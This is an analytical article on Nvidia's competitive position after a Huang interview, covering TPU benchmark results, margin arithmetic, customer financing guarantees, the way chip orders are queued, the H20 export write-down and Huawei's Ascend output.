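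### The benchmark that TPUs and Trainium stayed out of

Huang cited SemiAnalysis's InferenceMAX benchmark as evidence that Nvidia's systems were the cheapest to use. He said anyone could take part, but "TPU won't come, Trainium won't come." He was right that Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium were absent in April 2026, when the published results covered only Nvidia and AMD. But SemiAnalysis had said two months earlier that it would add both chips later in the year, so their absence didn't prove that Google and Amazon were afraid of the result. Google has also entered TPUs several times in MLPerf, an older industry benchmark that Huang mentioned in the same answer.

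The first TPU results came out on 7 September, and Nvidia lost some of the comparisons. Ibarra and colleagues ran Qwen3.5 on the Ironwood TPU and on two Blackwell processors, the B200 and the newer B300, using eight-bit numbers throughout. At 100 tokens a second per user, a million tokens cost about 18 cents on the TPU, 22 cents on the B200 and 28 cents on the B300. At 20 tokens a second, the TPU produced 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 96% more than the B300. Nvidia's chips were faster at most settings, but the TPU's lower cost made up for the difference.

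The comparison left out some of Nvidia's main strengths. Ironwood has no built-in support for four-bit numbers, and Nvidia still leads when its chips use them. Google also hadn't finished the public software for disaggregated serving, in which one group of chips reads the user's request and another writes the answer. When a GB300 rack used this method and the TPU didn't, Nvidia was about 30% better per dollar at mid-range response times, though the TPU was competitive at the slow and fast ends. At its most cost-effective setting, the TPU took an average of 5.4 seconds to produce the first token, compared with 3.75 for the B200.

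Ibarra and colleagues expect Google to close the gap with better software. Google's next chip for running models, the TPU 8i, supports four-bit numbers. Huang had said nobody could show him a platform with better performance for its total cost. By September, Google's TPU had beaten two of Nvidia's current processors on that measure, although Nvidia's best rack could still do better.

Trainium was still missing from SemiAnalysis's site in late September. Dylan Patel had told Sequoia Capital that Amazon was helping to add it, so Huang's complaint was half out of date and might soon be entirely so. Even then, InferenceX couldn't test Amazon's claim that Trainium has cut some customers' training costs by up to 50%, because it measures the cost of running a model, not of training one.

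### What a buyer saves by avoiding Nvidia's margin

Patel then suggested that a rival chip doesn't need to match Nvidia's, because if 70% of the price is Nvidia's margin, a company that makes its own chip can accept one up to 70% worse. Huang answered that the companies that help build ASICs have margins of 65%, and asked, "What are you really saving?"

If a chip costs $30 to make, Nvidia sells it for $100 at a 70% margin. A supplier with a 65% margin sells the same chip for about $86, which saves the buyer 14%. The cheaper chip would be a bad deal if it were even 20% slower. But Nvidia's margin was close to 75% in the quarters around the interview. At that margin, Nvidia sells the chip for $120, and the saving from choosing the 65% supplier doubles to 29%.

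| Seller's gross margin | Price of a chip that costs $30 | Saving if Nvidia's margin is 70% | Saving if Nvidia's margin is 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | $86 | 14% | 29% |
| 55% | $67 | 33% | 44% |
| 0% | $30 | 70% | 75% |

Huang's figure of 65% is probably a little high for Broadcom, Google's main TPU partner. Broadcom doesn't publish a separate margin for custom AI chips. Its semiconductor division had a gross margin of about 68% in late 2025, but its managers told investors that growing sales of AI chips were lowering the company's overall margin. Outsiders can't tell whether Broadcom's margin on TPUs is 65% or 55%, and the table shows how much that difference matters.

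Patel's case, in which the buyer pays almost no margin, is also too simple. Even Google pays Broadcom something, and it has to employ its own chip designers and programmers, whereas Nvidia's price includes that work. Buyers also spend roughly $40 on land, power and the building for every $100 of equipment, on Huang's own estimate of data-centre costs. A $100 Nvidia system then costs $140 in all, and a $30 system bought with no margin costs $70. If both use the same power, the cheaper chip has to be at least half as good to be worth buying, whereas under Patel's rule 30% as good would be enough. If the rival system carries Huang's 65% margin, it costs $126 in all, and its chip has to be 90% as good.

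SemiAnalysis's estimates for real systems imply a saving between the two arguments' figures of 14% and 70%. Ibarra and colleagues put Google's cost of owning and running an Ironwood chip at $1.03 an hour. Their results suggest about $1.21 for an outside buyer and $1.73 for a B200 user. So compared with a B200, Ironwood saves an outside buyer about 30% per hour and Google about 40%.

Huang's argument is strongest against AMD. Quilici and colleagues found that Nvidia was up to five times cheaper per token on the model GLM 5.3, at 150 tokens a second per user. At that speed, AMD's chips would have cost more to use even if AMD had given them away, because the customer would still pay for power and space. But this result depended on the software. With AMD's own program for running models, AMD's chips did better per dollar than Nvidia's GB300 rack on parts of the same test.

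In *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*, Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) estimate that the shares AMD promised OpenAI could be worth up to 105% of what OpenAI pays for AMD's processors, enough to make the chips effectively free. AMD evidently thought it needed to offer much more than a slightly lower margin to win a customer that size from Nvidia.

### One architecture, plus Groq

Near the end of the interview, Patel asked why Nvidia doesn't develop several completely different chips at once, since it has the money and nobody knows what AI will need. He suggested a processor the size of a wafer, like the one Cerebras makes, or a design without CUDA. Huang said Nvidia had tested such ideas in its simulator and found them worse. He said he would put any extra money into the architecture Nvidia already has.

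This fits his case for CUDA, because a second, incompatible design would start without the software or installed machines that he thinks make the first one valuable. But outsiders can't check the simulator, and its results depend on which models and speeds Nvidia's engineers assume customers will want.

Nvidia had already made one exception in December 2025, when it licensed technology from Groq, a start-up whose chips produce tokens very quickly, and hired Groq's founder in a deal that the press valued at about $20 billion. Huang said Nvidia would fold Groq's technology into CUDA. He explained that tokens used to be free or nearly free, so the only sensible aim was to produce as many as possible. Now some customers, such as software engineers, earn enough from AI to pay extra for faster answers, so a chip that produces fewer tokens can make sense if each token sells for much more.

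Some evidence suggests that this market exists. According to Dylan Patel and colleagues, Anthropic has charged six to 12 times its normal price for a mode that runs about two and a half times as fast. Anthropic didn't need special hardware, since ordinary AI chips can serve fewer people at higher speed. Groq's chips are meant to reach speeds at which GPUs become very inefficient.

Groq's original design, like Cerebras's, gets its speed from memory on the processor itself, so it doesn't need HBM. That could help Nvidia while HBM is scarce. But Dylan Patel told Sequoia Capital that such chips have great difficulty running very large models on long documents. He thinks customers mostly want fast answers from the best models, which are often the largest, so Nvidia will probably still need HBM for most of what it sells.

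## Investments in customers and the order in which they are served

Suppliers build factories for Nvidia because they expect its customers to keep buying. Some of those customers pay partly with Nvidia's money, or with loans that depend on its promises. If those customers couldn't buy without that help, Nvidia's sales give suppliers less reason to expand than they appear to.

In the interview, Patel cited reports that Nvidia had invested up to $30 billion in OpenAI and $10 billion in Anthropic. He also mentioned a $2 billion investment in CoreWeave and a promise to support the company with up to $6.3 billion, known as a backstop. Nvidia has since promised far more.

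### What Nvidia has put into its customers

In its filing for the quarter to 26 July, Nvidia (2026) valued its shares in other companies at $99 billion, up from $40 billion six months earlier. Over those six months, it bought $42.4 billion of shares and sold $7.2 billion. Gains in value made up most of the remaining increase of nearly $24 billion. The total also includes stakes in suppliers such as Lumentum and Coherent, and Nvidia doesn't say how much of it is in customers.

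The table gives the amounts from that filing, which includes a guarantee signed in August.

| Kind of support | Amount | When Nvidia loses money |
|---|---|---|
| Shares it owns | $99 billion | If their value falls |
| Shares it has promised to buy | $25 billion | If their value falls after it buys them |
| Agreements with AI cloud companies | $36 billion | If it has to rent computing power it doesn't need |
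| Data-centre leases meant for other companies | $20 billion | If nobody takes them over |
| Guarantees of other companies' leases and power payments | $108.5 billion | If the tenants default |

Adding these up would be misleading, because Nvidia has already paid for the shares and may never pay anything on the guarantees. By 25 October, the most it could owe on guarantees had risen to $118 billion, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) reports that Nvidia had paid nothing on them by then, but the largest guarantee doesn't start until fiscal 2029.

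The Information gives a headline figure of more than $170 billion in *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds*. Neoclouds are specialist AI cloud companies such as CoreWeave. The last three rows of the table total $164.5 billion, so the two counts may overlap heavily. If they do, most of the money supports a site for OpenAI, which isn't a neocloud.

### How a backstop and a residual-value guarantee work

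Under a September 2025 agreement with CoreWeave, Nvidia has to pay for computing capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to anyone else.

Suppose a cloud company wants a loan to buy $100 million of Nvidia systems, which it hopes to rent out for $40 million a year. The bank worries that some will sit unused, so Nvidia promises to rent any capacity customers don't take, at the same price. If customers take 70% of the capacity, Nvidia pays $12 million that year. The cloud company receives $40 million a year however much customers rent, and the bank can lend against that income.

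The $36 billion of newer agreements work in much the same way and typically last six years. A cloud company can take back the capacity it has promised to Nvidia and sell it to someone who pays more. Nvidia may then get a share of the revenue.

A residual-value guarantee promises that equipment will be worth at least a set amount later. Suppose the cloud company still owes $20 million after four years, and the bank is relying on the used systems to cover that debt. Nvidia guarantees that they will be worth at least $20 million. If they sell for $12 million, Nvidia pays the missing $8 million. If they sell for $25 million, it pays nothing.

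Nvidia's largest guarantee, of up to $105 billion, supports OpenAI's leases at a campus that SB Energy is building in Pike County, Ohio. Nvidia filed the contract as a "residual value guaranty", according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap*. But Nvidia has to pay if OpenAI defaults, so the contract is closer to a rent guarantee.

The leases cover 4.25 gigawatts of computing and last 20 years. SB Energy will build the site in nine phases, and each part of the guarantee starts when its lease does. Nvidia's risk shrinks as OpenAI pays, and the guarantee ends early if OpenAI earns a good enough credit rating. In return, with limited exceptions, the site will run only Nvidia's systems. In November Kress added that financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment all had to be under way first, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its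 data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026).

### Why Nvidia doesn't run a cloud

Patel asked why Nvidia didn't use its cash to buy its own systems and rent them out. Huang cited his rule that Nvidia should leave to others whatever they would do anyway. He applied the rule to lending too, saying that other companies were already in the financing business and that he would rather work with them than become a financier.

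But Huang also said that without Nvidia's help, CoreWeave would not exist and two other neoclouds, Nscale and Nebius, would not be where they are. Patel had understood Huang to say that Nvidia wasn't trying to prop up neoclouds, and asked how both could be true. Huang replied that the founders have to come to Nvidia with a plan and the expertise to carry it out. Nvidia then helps them get started, he said, and hopes they soon won't need its help.

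Huang could still be right that clouds would appear without Nvidia, if Amazon, Microsoft and Google would have provided the computing instead. In that case Nvidia had a more specific reason to help the neoclouds, though Huang didn't put it that way. Unlike CoreWeave, those three companies design their own AI chips.

Nvidia also has a commercial reason not to open a large cloud, since it would be competing with its biggest customers. Hyperscalers provided $60.1 billion, or 52%, of its revenue in the third quarter of fiscal 2027, secwatch.observer reports. Nvidia would also wait years to collect in rent what it now receives soon after delivery.

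Since the interview, Nvidia has moved much closer to being a financier. It introduced the new cloud agreements in the following quarter and signed the Ohio guarantee in August. Also in August, it signed preliminary agreements with several large investment firms to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. This plan fits Huang's description better because the firms would assess the projects and provide the money, though Nvidia might guarantee part of the equipment's later value.

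Huang told Patel that Nvidia avoids picking winners among AI developers, and that when he invests in one he invests in all. He gave Nvidia's own history as the reason. When Nvidia started, he said, it was one of about 60 companies making 3D graphics chips, and its first design was "precisely wrong", so a sensible investor would have bet against it. Still, Nvidia's reported investment in OpenAI is three times the one in Anthropic, and OpenAI also has the Ohio guarantee. The developers may have asked for different amounts, but such unequal support could still help decide who wins.

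### The chance to fund Anthropic

Huang regretted not investing in Anthropic early and said, "I'm not going to make that same mistake again." He had assumed that AI developers could raise money from venture capitalists, as other start-ups do. He later realised that no venture capitalist would put $5 billion to $10 billion into an AI lab, so the money had to come from suppliers. Google and Amazon provided it, and Anthropic used their chips in return.

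He also said Nvidia couldn't have afforded it at the time. That is hard to accept for late 2023, because Nvidia's board approved another $25 billion for share buybacks a month before Amazon announced its first investment, of up to $4 billion. Huang's other explanation, that such an investment "wasn't in our sensibility", seems closer to the truth.

The mistake may have been expensive, since Anthropic later ordered several gigawatts of Google's TPUs. But Anthropic probably would have wanted more than one supplier anyway.

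### Whether the demand is circular

Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all on Nvidia systems. Nvidia records $10 billion of revenue. The systems cost it only about $2.5 billion to make, so in effect it has paid that much for shares priced at $10 billion. If the developer earns enough from its AI to keep buying, Nvidia has helped a real customer grow. If not, the sale depended on Nvidia's own money, and a supplier that built a factory because of that sale has overestimated demand.

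Telecom equipment makers had this problem around 2000. Lucent and Nortel lent new phone companies money to buy their equipment. When many of those companies failed, the lenders lost the loans and the future orders.

Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026) notes the criticism of Nvidia's investments in OpenAI and CoreWeave, but the $70 billion in its headline looks too high. The two amounts it lists for fiscal 2026 add up to $58.1 billion, and the larger one is for marketable securities, a category that often includes government bonds. At the end of that year, all of Nvidia's shares in other companies were worth $40 billion.

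The best reply to the critics is that Nvidia's revenue is much larger than its investments. In the first half of fiscal 2027, it spent $42.4 billion on shares, equal to 24% of its revenue. Even if all of that money had been spent on Nvidia's products, about three-quarters of its revenue would have come from elsewhere. But the critics' case is much stronger than it was a year earlier, when the figure was only 1.4%.

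For OpenAI, the comparison is more favourable to Nvidia. Nvidia (2025) announced that OpenAI would deploy at least ten gigawatts of its systems and that Anthropic would start with one. Huang's estimate of data-centre costs implies that the equipment for a gigawatt costs at least $33 billion. Nvidia's $30 billion investment in OpenAI would therefore pay for less than a tenth of the equipment for ten gigawatts, while its $10 billion investment in Anthropic could pay for up to 30% of the equipment for one.

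OpenAI has to get the rest from customers, lenders and other investors. Some of them may pay only because Nvidia is involved, so Nvidia's involvement can add more to demand than its own spending does. The Ohio guarantee, for example, supports a huge project before Nvidia has paid anything.

Nvidia's sales figures don't separate the customers it funds from the others. The large cloud companies, or hyperscalers, can pay for their own equipment, but they rent much of it to OpenAI and Anthropic. The other main group of data-centre customers includes neoclouds that Nvidia supports, as well as governments and manufacturers that it may not fund. Sales to this second group reached $47.5 billion in the third quarter, up 195% in a year, while sales to hyperscalers rose about 71%. From the second quarter to the third, however, sales to hyperscalers rose 23% and sales to the second group rose 18%.

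Huang replied that demand had spread to more AI developers. When Nvidia (2026) announced its results in August, he said that a year earlier "one lab alone was driving the buildout", and that there were now many. If he was right about the previous year, the critics had good reason to worry then.

The shortage also weakens the charge of circular demand, at least for now. If Nvidia can't fill all its orders, a system it helps one customer buy could have been sold to another. Its money then affects who gets the systems more than how many it sells. This defence fails once supply catches up with demand, and much of Nvidia's support is for later years. The first Ohio lease should start in fiscal 2029, when a large part of Nvidia's supply commitments also falls due.

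Some neoclouds already have trouble raising money. Dina (2026) reports in *Huang* that in October Huang called demand for them "off the charts" while Nvidia was in talks to support Firmus, an AI data-centre company whose public share sale had failed. Demand could still be that strong, because a company can have plenty of customers and look too risky to investors. But if Nvidia has to replace those investors, it takes on the risk they refused.

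### Baker's case for cheap financing as a moat

Gavin Baker, the investor who estimated that Nvidia had locked up most of the key supply, sees this financing as another moat. In his example, reported by 华尔街见闻, the buyer of a $50 billion data centre with Nvidia systems puts in $15 billion and borrows the rest. Firms such as Blackstone and KKR lend the money because Nvidia guarantees part of the equipment's later value. Baker thinks the buyer of a TPU data centre would have to put in at least twice as much and pay a higher interest rate.

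With $15 billion, a buyer could therefore build a $50 billion data centre using Nvidia systems, but only a $25 billion one using TPUs. Financing costs would also differ. If shareholders want a 15% return, and lenders charge 7% for the Nvidia project and 8% for the TPU one, financing a $50 billion data centre costs the Nvidia buyer $4.7 billion a year and the TPU buyer $6.1 billion. If both write off the data centre over five years, the TPU buyer's total yearly cost is about 10% higher. That would reduce the saving from a cheaper chip, but it wouldn't eliminate a 30% saving.

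Baker says Nvidia takes almost no risk as long as the guarantee is smaller than its gross profit on the chips. This is reasonable for a sale that Nvidia couldn't have made otherwise, but during a shortage it could have sold the same chips to a customer who needed no guarantee, and kept the profit without the risk.

The Ohio guarantee comes close to Baker's limit. If Nvidia supplied all the equipment for 4.25 gigawatts at $35 billion a gigawatt, its sales would be about $149 billion. At a 72% margin, its gross profit would be $107 billion, just above the $105 billion it could owe. Replacing the equipment during the 20-year leases would bring in more profit, but only if OpenAI was still paying.

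Nvidia's guarantees are also likely to come due together. If demand for AI fell sharply, tenants would default, and used chips and Nvidia's stakes in AI companies would lose value. Nvidia's sales would also drop, while it still owed hundreds of billions of dollars for parts. Nvidia's money helps persuade suppliers to expand and lenders to lend more, so if its forecast is wrong, it could lose money on both its orders for parts and its financing of customers.

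Liang (2026) suggests in *Nvidia underwrites its own demand* that this financing may be harder to copy than Nvidia's chips. It would be hard for a start-up to copy, but Google did something similar in 2025, when it guaranteed more than $3 billion of lease payments by Fluidstack, a cloud company, to the data-centre owner TeraWulf. Baker ranks direct investment by a chip supplier as the best kind of deal, ahead of residual-value guarantees, and gives Google's and Amazon's investments in Anthropic as his example.

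### First in, first out

Patel suggested that Nvidia used the shortage to support neoclouds by giving them chips that a richer customer might have bought. Huang rejected this and said Nvidia never sells to the highest bidder. He said it works out a forecast with each customer, requires a purchase order, and then serves orders "first in, first out". If a customer's data centre isn't ready, Nvidia may serve someone else first so that finished systems don't sit unused.

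Nvidia's gross margin supports the claim about price. It stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 75% for three quarters in which customers wanted more than Nvidia could supply. If Nvidia had raised its prices by 20% with the same costs, the margin would have risen to about 79%. Nvidia also says its prices generally don't follow short-term changes in its costs. It has revised its prices for fiscal 2028, but it could do that without breaking earlier quotes.

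There is much less evidence about the order in which Nvidia serves its customers. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, told analysts in 2024 that he and Elon Musk had begged Huang for chips over dinner. Huang confirmed the dinner to Patel but said that nobody begged and that they only had to place an order. Ellison may have been joking, but if he wasn't, at least one very large customer thought a personal appeal might help.

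CoreWeave and Nebius, both of which have had Nvidia's support, were among the first companies to get Vera Rubin racks, alongside three much larger cloud companies. Nvidia might have favoured them, or they might have ordered early and had suitable buildings ready. Outsiders can't tell without the order dates, though the competition authorities that have asked Nvidia about its allocation could demand those dates.

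Nvidia can also move a customer forward in the queue even if its sales staff follow the order dates exactly, as Huang's rule requires. A neocloud needs money to place an order and a powered building before it can take delivery, and Nvidia can help it get both by investing in it or guaranteeing its lease.

### Why a seller might hold its price in a shortage

Huang called changing prices with demand "a bad business practice" and said he would rather be dependable. Keeping prices steady is also in Nvidia's interest, because its customers have to spend heavily before the chips arrive. Suppose a cloud company builds a $15 billion site after Nvidia quotes $35 billion for the equipment. Once the site is finished, Nvidia could raise the price to $45 billion, and the customer might have to pay. A customer that expected this would build less or design the site for another company's chips.

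An auction would also send more chips to the richest buyers, several of which are developing chips to replace Nvidia's. Higher prices would give them another reason to finish those chips sooner. By holding its prices steady, Nvidia gives up some profit now but keeps more customers who depend on it.

When Nvidia charges less than buyers would pay, the difference goes to whoever gets the chips. If it charges $100 for a system that someone else would buy for $130, the customer at the front of the queue gains $30. Nvidia recovers a little of this when it owns shares in that customer or receives part of the customer's rental income. Because a place in the queue is valuable, customers have good reason to ask how Nvidia assigns it.

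A queue can also distort demand, because customers who expect to wait may order early and order more than they need. In 2001 Cisco wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory after orders for its networking equipment collapsed, partly because customers had ordered too much during a shortage. Nvidia would pass such inflated orders on to its suppliers through its own forecasts.

Checking that data centres are ready and asking for money in advance both reduce this risk. Nvidia received $15.6 billion in advance payments in the first half of fiscal 2027, twice as much as a year earlier. That was still less than 9% of its revenue in that period.

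## The H20 write-down: when a market closed to chips already ordered

In April 2025 the US government stopped Nvidia from delivering H20 chips that Chinese customers had ordered. Nvidia had already ordered parts for that market, and it wrote off $4.5 billion.

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the Biden administration tightened its export rules in October 2023. Those rules limited how fast a chip could calculate, so Nvidia cut the arithmetic speed of its Hopper design to about 15% of the H100's but kept the fast memory, which the rules didn't restrict. The H20 was fairly good at running AI models but poor at training them. Sternlicht's *Nvidia's chips are among the world's hottest commodities* (2025) cites a Reuters report that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent bought H20s after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its chatbot in January 2025.

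### From a licence rule to a $4.5 billion charge

On 9 April the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any chip with as much memory bandwidth or as fast a connection to other chips, features that the older rules had not restricted. Officials said someone might use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer. On 14 April they added that the rule would last indefinitely, and the next day NVIDIA (2025) warned investors to expect charges of up to about $5.5 billion. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a Reuters report, noted that nobody knew how many licences the government would grant, if any.

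Nvidia records the parts it buys as an asset and counts their cost as an expense when it sells the product. If it decides it can't sell the product, it has to record the loss at once. It does the same for parts that haven't arrived yet if it can't cancel the order, because it still owes the money.

Suppose Nvidia has $100 million of finished chips for a market that closes, and a binding order for $60 million of memory, of which it can use $20 million in other products. It takes a $140 million charge, $100 million for the chips and $40 million for the memory it can't use, even though it hasn't yet paid for the memory. If it later sells the chips for $30 million, the full amount is gross profit because it has already recorded their cost.

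NVIDIA (2025) announced on 28 May that the actual charge was $4.5 billion. In FactSet's transcript, *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Kress explains that the company had found uses for some of the materials. Reuse saved at most $1 billion, less than a fifth of the first estimate.

Kress also said that Nvidia's purchases had matched orders it had already received from customers. This makes the case more worrying than a bad forecast would be, because the Chinese orders gave Nvidia no protection once the law forbade delivery. She complained that the government had allowed no grace period for selling the stock.

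Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before 9 April. It could not ship another $2.5 billion, and had planned for about $8 billion in the next quarter. Kress said there were further orders after that but gave no figure. An analyst on the call recalled an earlier company estimate of about $15 billion in total.

Gross margin for the quarter, on the company's adjusted measure, fell to 61.0%. Without the charge it would have been 71.3%.

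### How much of the year's lower margin came from the H20

Nvidia's gross margin fell from 75.0% in fiscal 2025 to 71.1% in fiscal 2026. *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, in Nvidia's February 2026 annual report, attributes the fall to the H20 charge and the change from selling Hopper servers to selling complete Blackwell systems.

The charge equalled 2.1% of the year's revenue, so on its own it would account for slightly more than half of the fall. But Nvidia writes off some parts every year. It set aside $3.7 billion for excess parts and orders in fiscal 2025, when there was no H20 charge, and $7.2 billion in fiscal 2026. After allowing for written-off stock it later sold and orders it settled, these provisions lowered the margin by 2.3 percentage points in fiscal 2025 and 2.6 in fiscal 2026.

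Write-offs as a whole therefore explain only 0.3 points of the 3.9-point fall. Demand was very strong in fiscal 2026, and Nvidia wrote off less of everything else, which offset most of the H20's effect. In a weaker year, the H20 charge might have come on top of the usual losses.

### Stock that Nvidia did manage to sell

Huang told investors in May 2025 that the H20 inventory could not be "sold or repurposed", and Kress said the chip had no market outside China. Arash Azadegan, a professor of supply-chain management at Rutgers, agreed that it would be hard to sell elsewhere. He told Sternlicht that the chip would need expensive changes to be useful there, and that selling it at a discount could distract customers from Blackwell.

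NVIDIA (2025) reported in August that it had sold about $650 million of H20s to a buyer outside China in the quarter to 27 July, and had reversed $180 million of the charge. The reversal reduced Nvidia's costs, although Fortune (2025) described it as an addition to revenue. It was only 4% of the original charge, so the published figures suggest Huang was right about most of the stock, though not all of it.

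### Licences, a revenue share and a tariff

In August 2025 the government granted licences to ship some H20s to certain Chinese customers. Officials said they expected 15% of the revenue in return, but when Nvidia reported its results that month, they had published no rule requiring the payment.

The licences hardly revived the business. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in about ten weeks before the April rule, but sold only about $60 million under the licences, according to its annual report. China's government had discouraged companies from buying the chip. According to VectorShift, Nvidia told investors in November that large orders had never come because of geopolitical issues and increasing competition in China. Fortune (2025) called that quarter's data-centre chip sales to China "essentially nil".

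Two weeks after those results, Huang spoke at CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025) records his joke that Nvidia was probably the first company in history to be "banned on both sides".

The Trump administration then allowed limited sales of the H200, a much more powerful Hopper chip. In February 2026 it licensed Nvidia to ship small amounts to specific Chinese customers. The chips must first go to the United States for inspection, and Nvidia pays a 25% tariff when they arrive. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government taxes the chips on their way in. Nvidia said later that month that it had earned nothing from the programme so far and didn't know whether China would let the chips in.

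The table separates the charge from the lost sales and from the payments to the government.

| Item | Amount | Effect on Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| H20 charge, quarter to April 2025 | $4.5 billion | Extra cost |
| H20 orders it couldn't ship that quarter | $2.5 billion | Lost revenue |
| H20 orders planned for the next quarter | about $8 billion | Lost revenue |
| H20s sold outside China, quarter to July 2025 | about $650 million | Revenue |
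| Part of the charge reversed, same quarter | $180 million | Lower cost |
| H20s sold to China under licence | about $60 million | Revenue |
| Government's 15% share of those sales | about $9 million, if collected | Payment |
| 25% tariff on H200s for China | no sales by February 2026 | Payment |

Adding the charge to the lost sales would count the cost of some parts twice. Suppose a chip costs $40 to make and would have sold for $100. Nvidia makes $60 if it sells the chip and loses $40 if it can't. The difference is $100, the same as the lost revenue, so the lost revenue already includes the wasted $40. The tariff is separate from both, because Nvidia owes it only when it brings chips into the United States.

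### No sign of a second large charge

The annual report of February 2026 mentions only the charge from April 2025. In the three quarters since that report, Nvidia's gross margin has stayed between 74.8% and 75.0%. Another $4.5 billion charge would have lowered the margin by almost four points even in the quarter with the highest revenue, so Nvidia almost certainly didn't take one. A smaller charge could be hidden among its ordinary write-offs, and Nvidia had not yet filed its full third-quarter report when it announced its results in November.

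The largest risk was probably Nvidia's stock of about 700,000 H200s. But customers outside China could also use H200s, and they were short of chips in 2026. Nvidia could have sold many of its H200s to them, perhaps for less than Chinese companies would have paid.

Nvidia's forecasts also no longer include revenue from data-centre computing in China. The August outlook left it out, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Sets Fiscal Third-Quarter Revenue Forecast at $108 Billion* (2026), and so did the November outlook of $130 billion for the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer. If sales resumed, they would add to the forecast.

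The exclusion covers only computing products for data centres. Customers headquartered in China, including Hong Kong, provided $19.7 billion, or 9%, of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2026, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales*. H20s sold to China made up less than a quarter of that. Nvidia also sells other products, such as graphics cards, and a company based in China may have its purchases delivered elsewhere.

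### What a similar loss would cost now

A supply commitment keeps parts away from rivals only because Nvidia has promised to pay for them, and it must pay even if its customers disappear. By October 2026 these commitments had reached $390 billion. If a tenth became worthless, Nvidia would lose $39 billion, about half of its third-quarter operating income. The company could survive that, but recording the whole loss in a quarter with $130 billion of revenue would cut its gross margin from about 71.5% to 41.5%.

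The H20 charge of April 2025 equalled about 10% of that quarter's revenue. On $130 billion of revenue, the same proportion would be about $13 billion, so a loss of only 3.4% of the commitments would do as much damage.

Nvidia has taken a proportionally bigger charge without any government ban. In the summer of 2022, demand for its gaming cards fell sharply, and it took charges of about $1.3 billion, mainly for excess stock and orders, in a quarter when revenue was only $6.7 billion. The same proportion of $130 billion would be about $26 billion. Demand for AI would have to fall abruptly for that to happen now, and Nvidia currently can't make enough to satisfy its customers. But the commitments run for years, and the shortage could end before they do.

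### Whether Nvidia could use the parts elsewhere

Much of Nvidia's recent increase in commitments is for memory, which is far more flexible than a chip designed for one country. If a government blocked a shipment of Rubin processors today, an American cloud company would buy them. Nvidia could sell few H20s to other customers, because those who could buy better chips had little reason to want one.

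Low-power DRAM can go into phones and many kinds of servers, but HBM is harder to reuse because each generation works only with particular processors. The H20 used HBM3 and Rubin uses HBM4, so Nvidia can't put leftover H20 memory into its newest systems. A supplier might let Nvidia change an order from one generation of memory to the next. That would greatly reduce Nvidia's risk, but whether its contracts allow it isn't public.

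Nvidia's high margin also protects it from write-downs. A company has to write down a product when it expects to sell it for less than it cost. If a system costs $25 to make and sells for $100, Nvidia could halve the price and still make a profit. An ordinary price war would therefore hurt its earnings without making its parts worthless. To cause a large charge, demand would have to fall so far that Nvidia couldn't use the parts before they were out of date, or at all.

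Because other companies can use the memory, Nvidia has good protection against losing one country's market. That would be little help if spending on AI fell worldwide, since those companies would also have too much memory and Nvidia would be trying to sell into a falling market.

Nvidia's risk also depends on which parts it has ordered. The parts that hold rivals back most are often the safest to own, because if AMD or Google wants the memory that Nvidia has reserved, Nvidia can probably find another buyer for it. A rack part that fits only Nvidia's systems would be worthless after a cancelled project, and reserving it does nothing to stop a competitor.

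### Huang's argument about Huawei

Huang thought losing China would cost Nvidia much more than $4.5 billion. He estimated China's AI chip market at about $50 billion a year, and told Patel that conceding it let Chinese companies "develop scale".

Huang's reasoning matches his explanation of Nvidia's own supply chain, which is that suppliers invest when they expect a company to sell what they make. With Nvidia out of the market, Huawei's customers have few alternatives, and Huawei can show their orders to suppliers such as SMIC, China's largest foundry. Those suppliers can then afford to build new factories, make more chips and get better at making them.

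At CSIS, Huang gave the example of 5G, the mobile network technology, saying that when other countries shut Huawei out, it had a billion phone users at home "all to themselves" and used that scale to export. The comparison is loose, because Huawei's large home market helped it without being closed to competitors. Huawei had overtaken Ericsson as the largest maker of telecom equipment years before the American restrictions of 2019, while Ericsson and Nokia were competing with it in China.

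Patel saw a tension between Huang's claims that Nvidia would win in China if it could compete, because its chips were better, and that China would do fine without them. Huang replied that people with no better choice take "the only choice" they have. Both claims can be true if Chinese companies prefer Nvidia's chips but can get by with Huawei's. But then Nvidia's sales would improve what Chinese developers could do, which was the reason Patel gave for restricting the chips.

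The licences of August 2025 also weaken Huang's case. They allowed some H20 sales to China, but Chinese companies bought almost none. By then Beijing was also protecting Huawei's market, so a change in American policy might not have been enough for Nvidia to win it back. Huang could answer that the ban had given China the reason and the confidence to do without Nvidia, and the timing is consistent with that. He told Patel that the policy had already accelerated China's chip industry.

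### How many chips Huawei makes

As evidence, Huang said Huawei had just had the largest year in its history. When Patel asked how many chips it had shipped, Huang said, "A ton. Millions."

Huawei doesn't publish that number. Its total revenue was a little over 880 billion yuan in 2025, slightly less than its record of 891 billion in 2020, so Huang may have been thinking only of its AI business. Most of Huawei's revenue comes from phones, telecom networks and other products.

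In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies in 2026 for Ascend, its line of AI processors. That figure is a target and doesn't measure actual production. Huawei's main processor at the time, the 910C, uses two dies, so 1.6 million would be enough for 800,000 processors. Patel thought a 910C had between a third and a half of the performance of an H200. Huawei's own specifications are higher, at roughly three-quarters of the H200's arithmetic speed and two-thirds of its memory bandwidth. If each 910C matched three-quarters of an H200, 800,000 of them would equal 600,000 H200s. Nvidia had more H200s than that in stock at the end of 2025, and the H200 was from its previous generation of chips.

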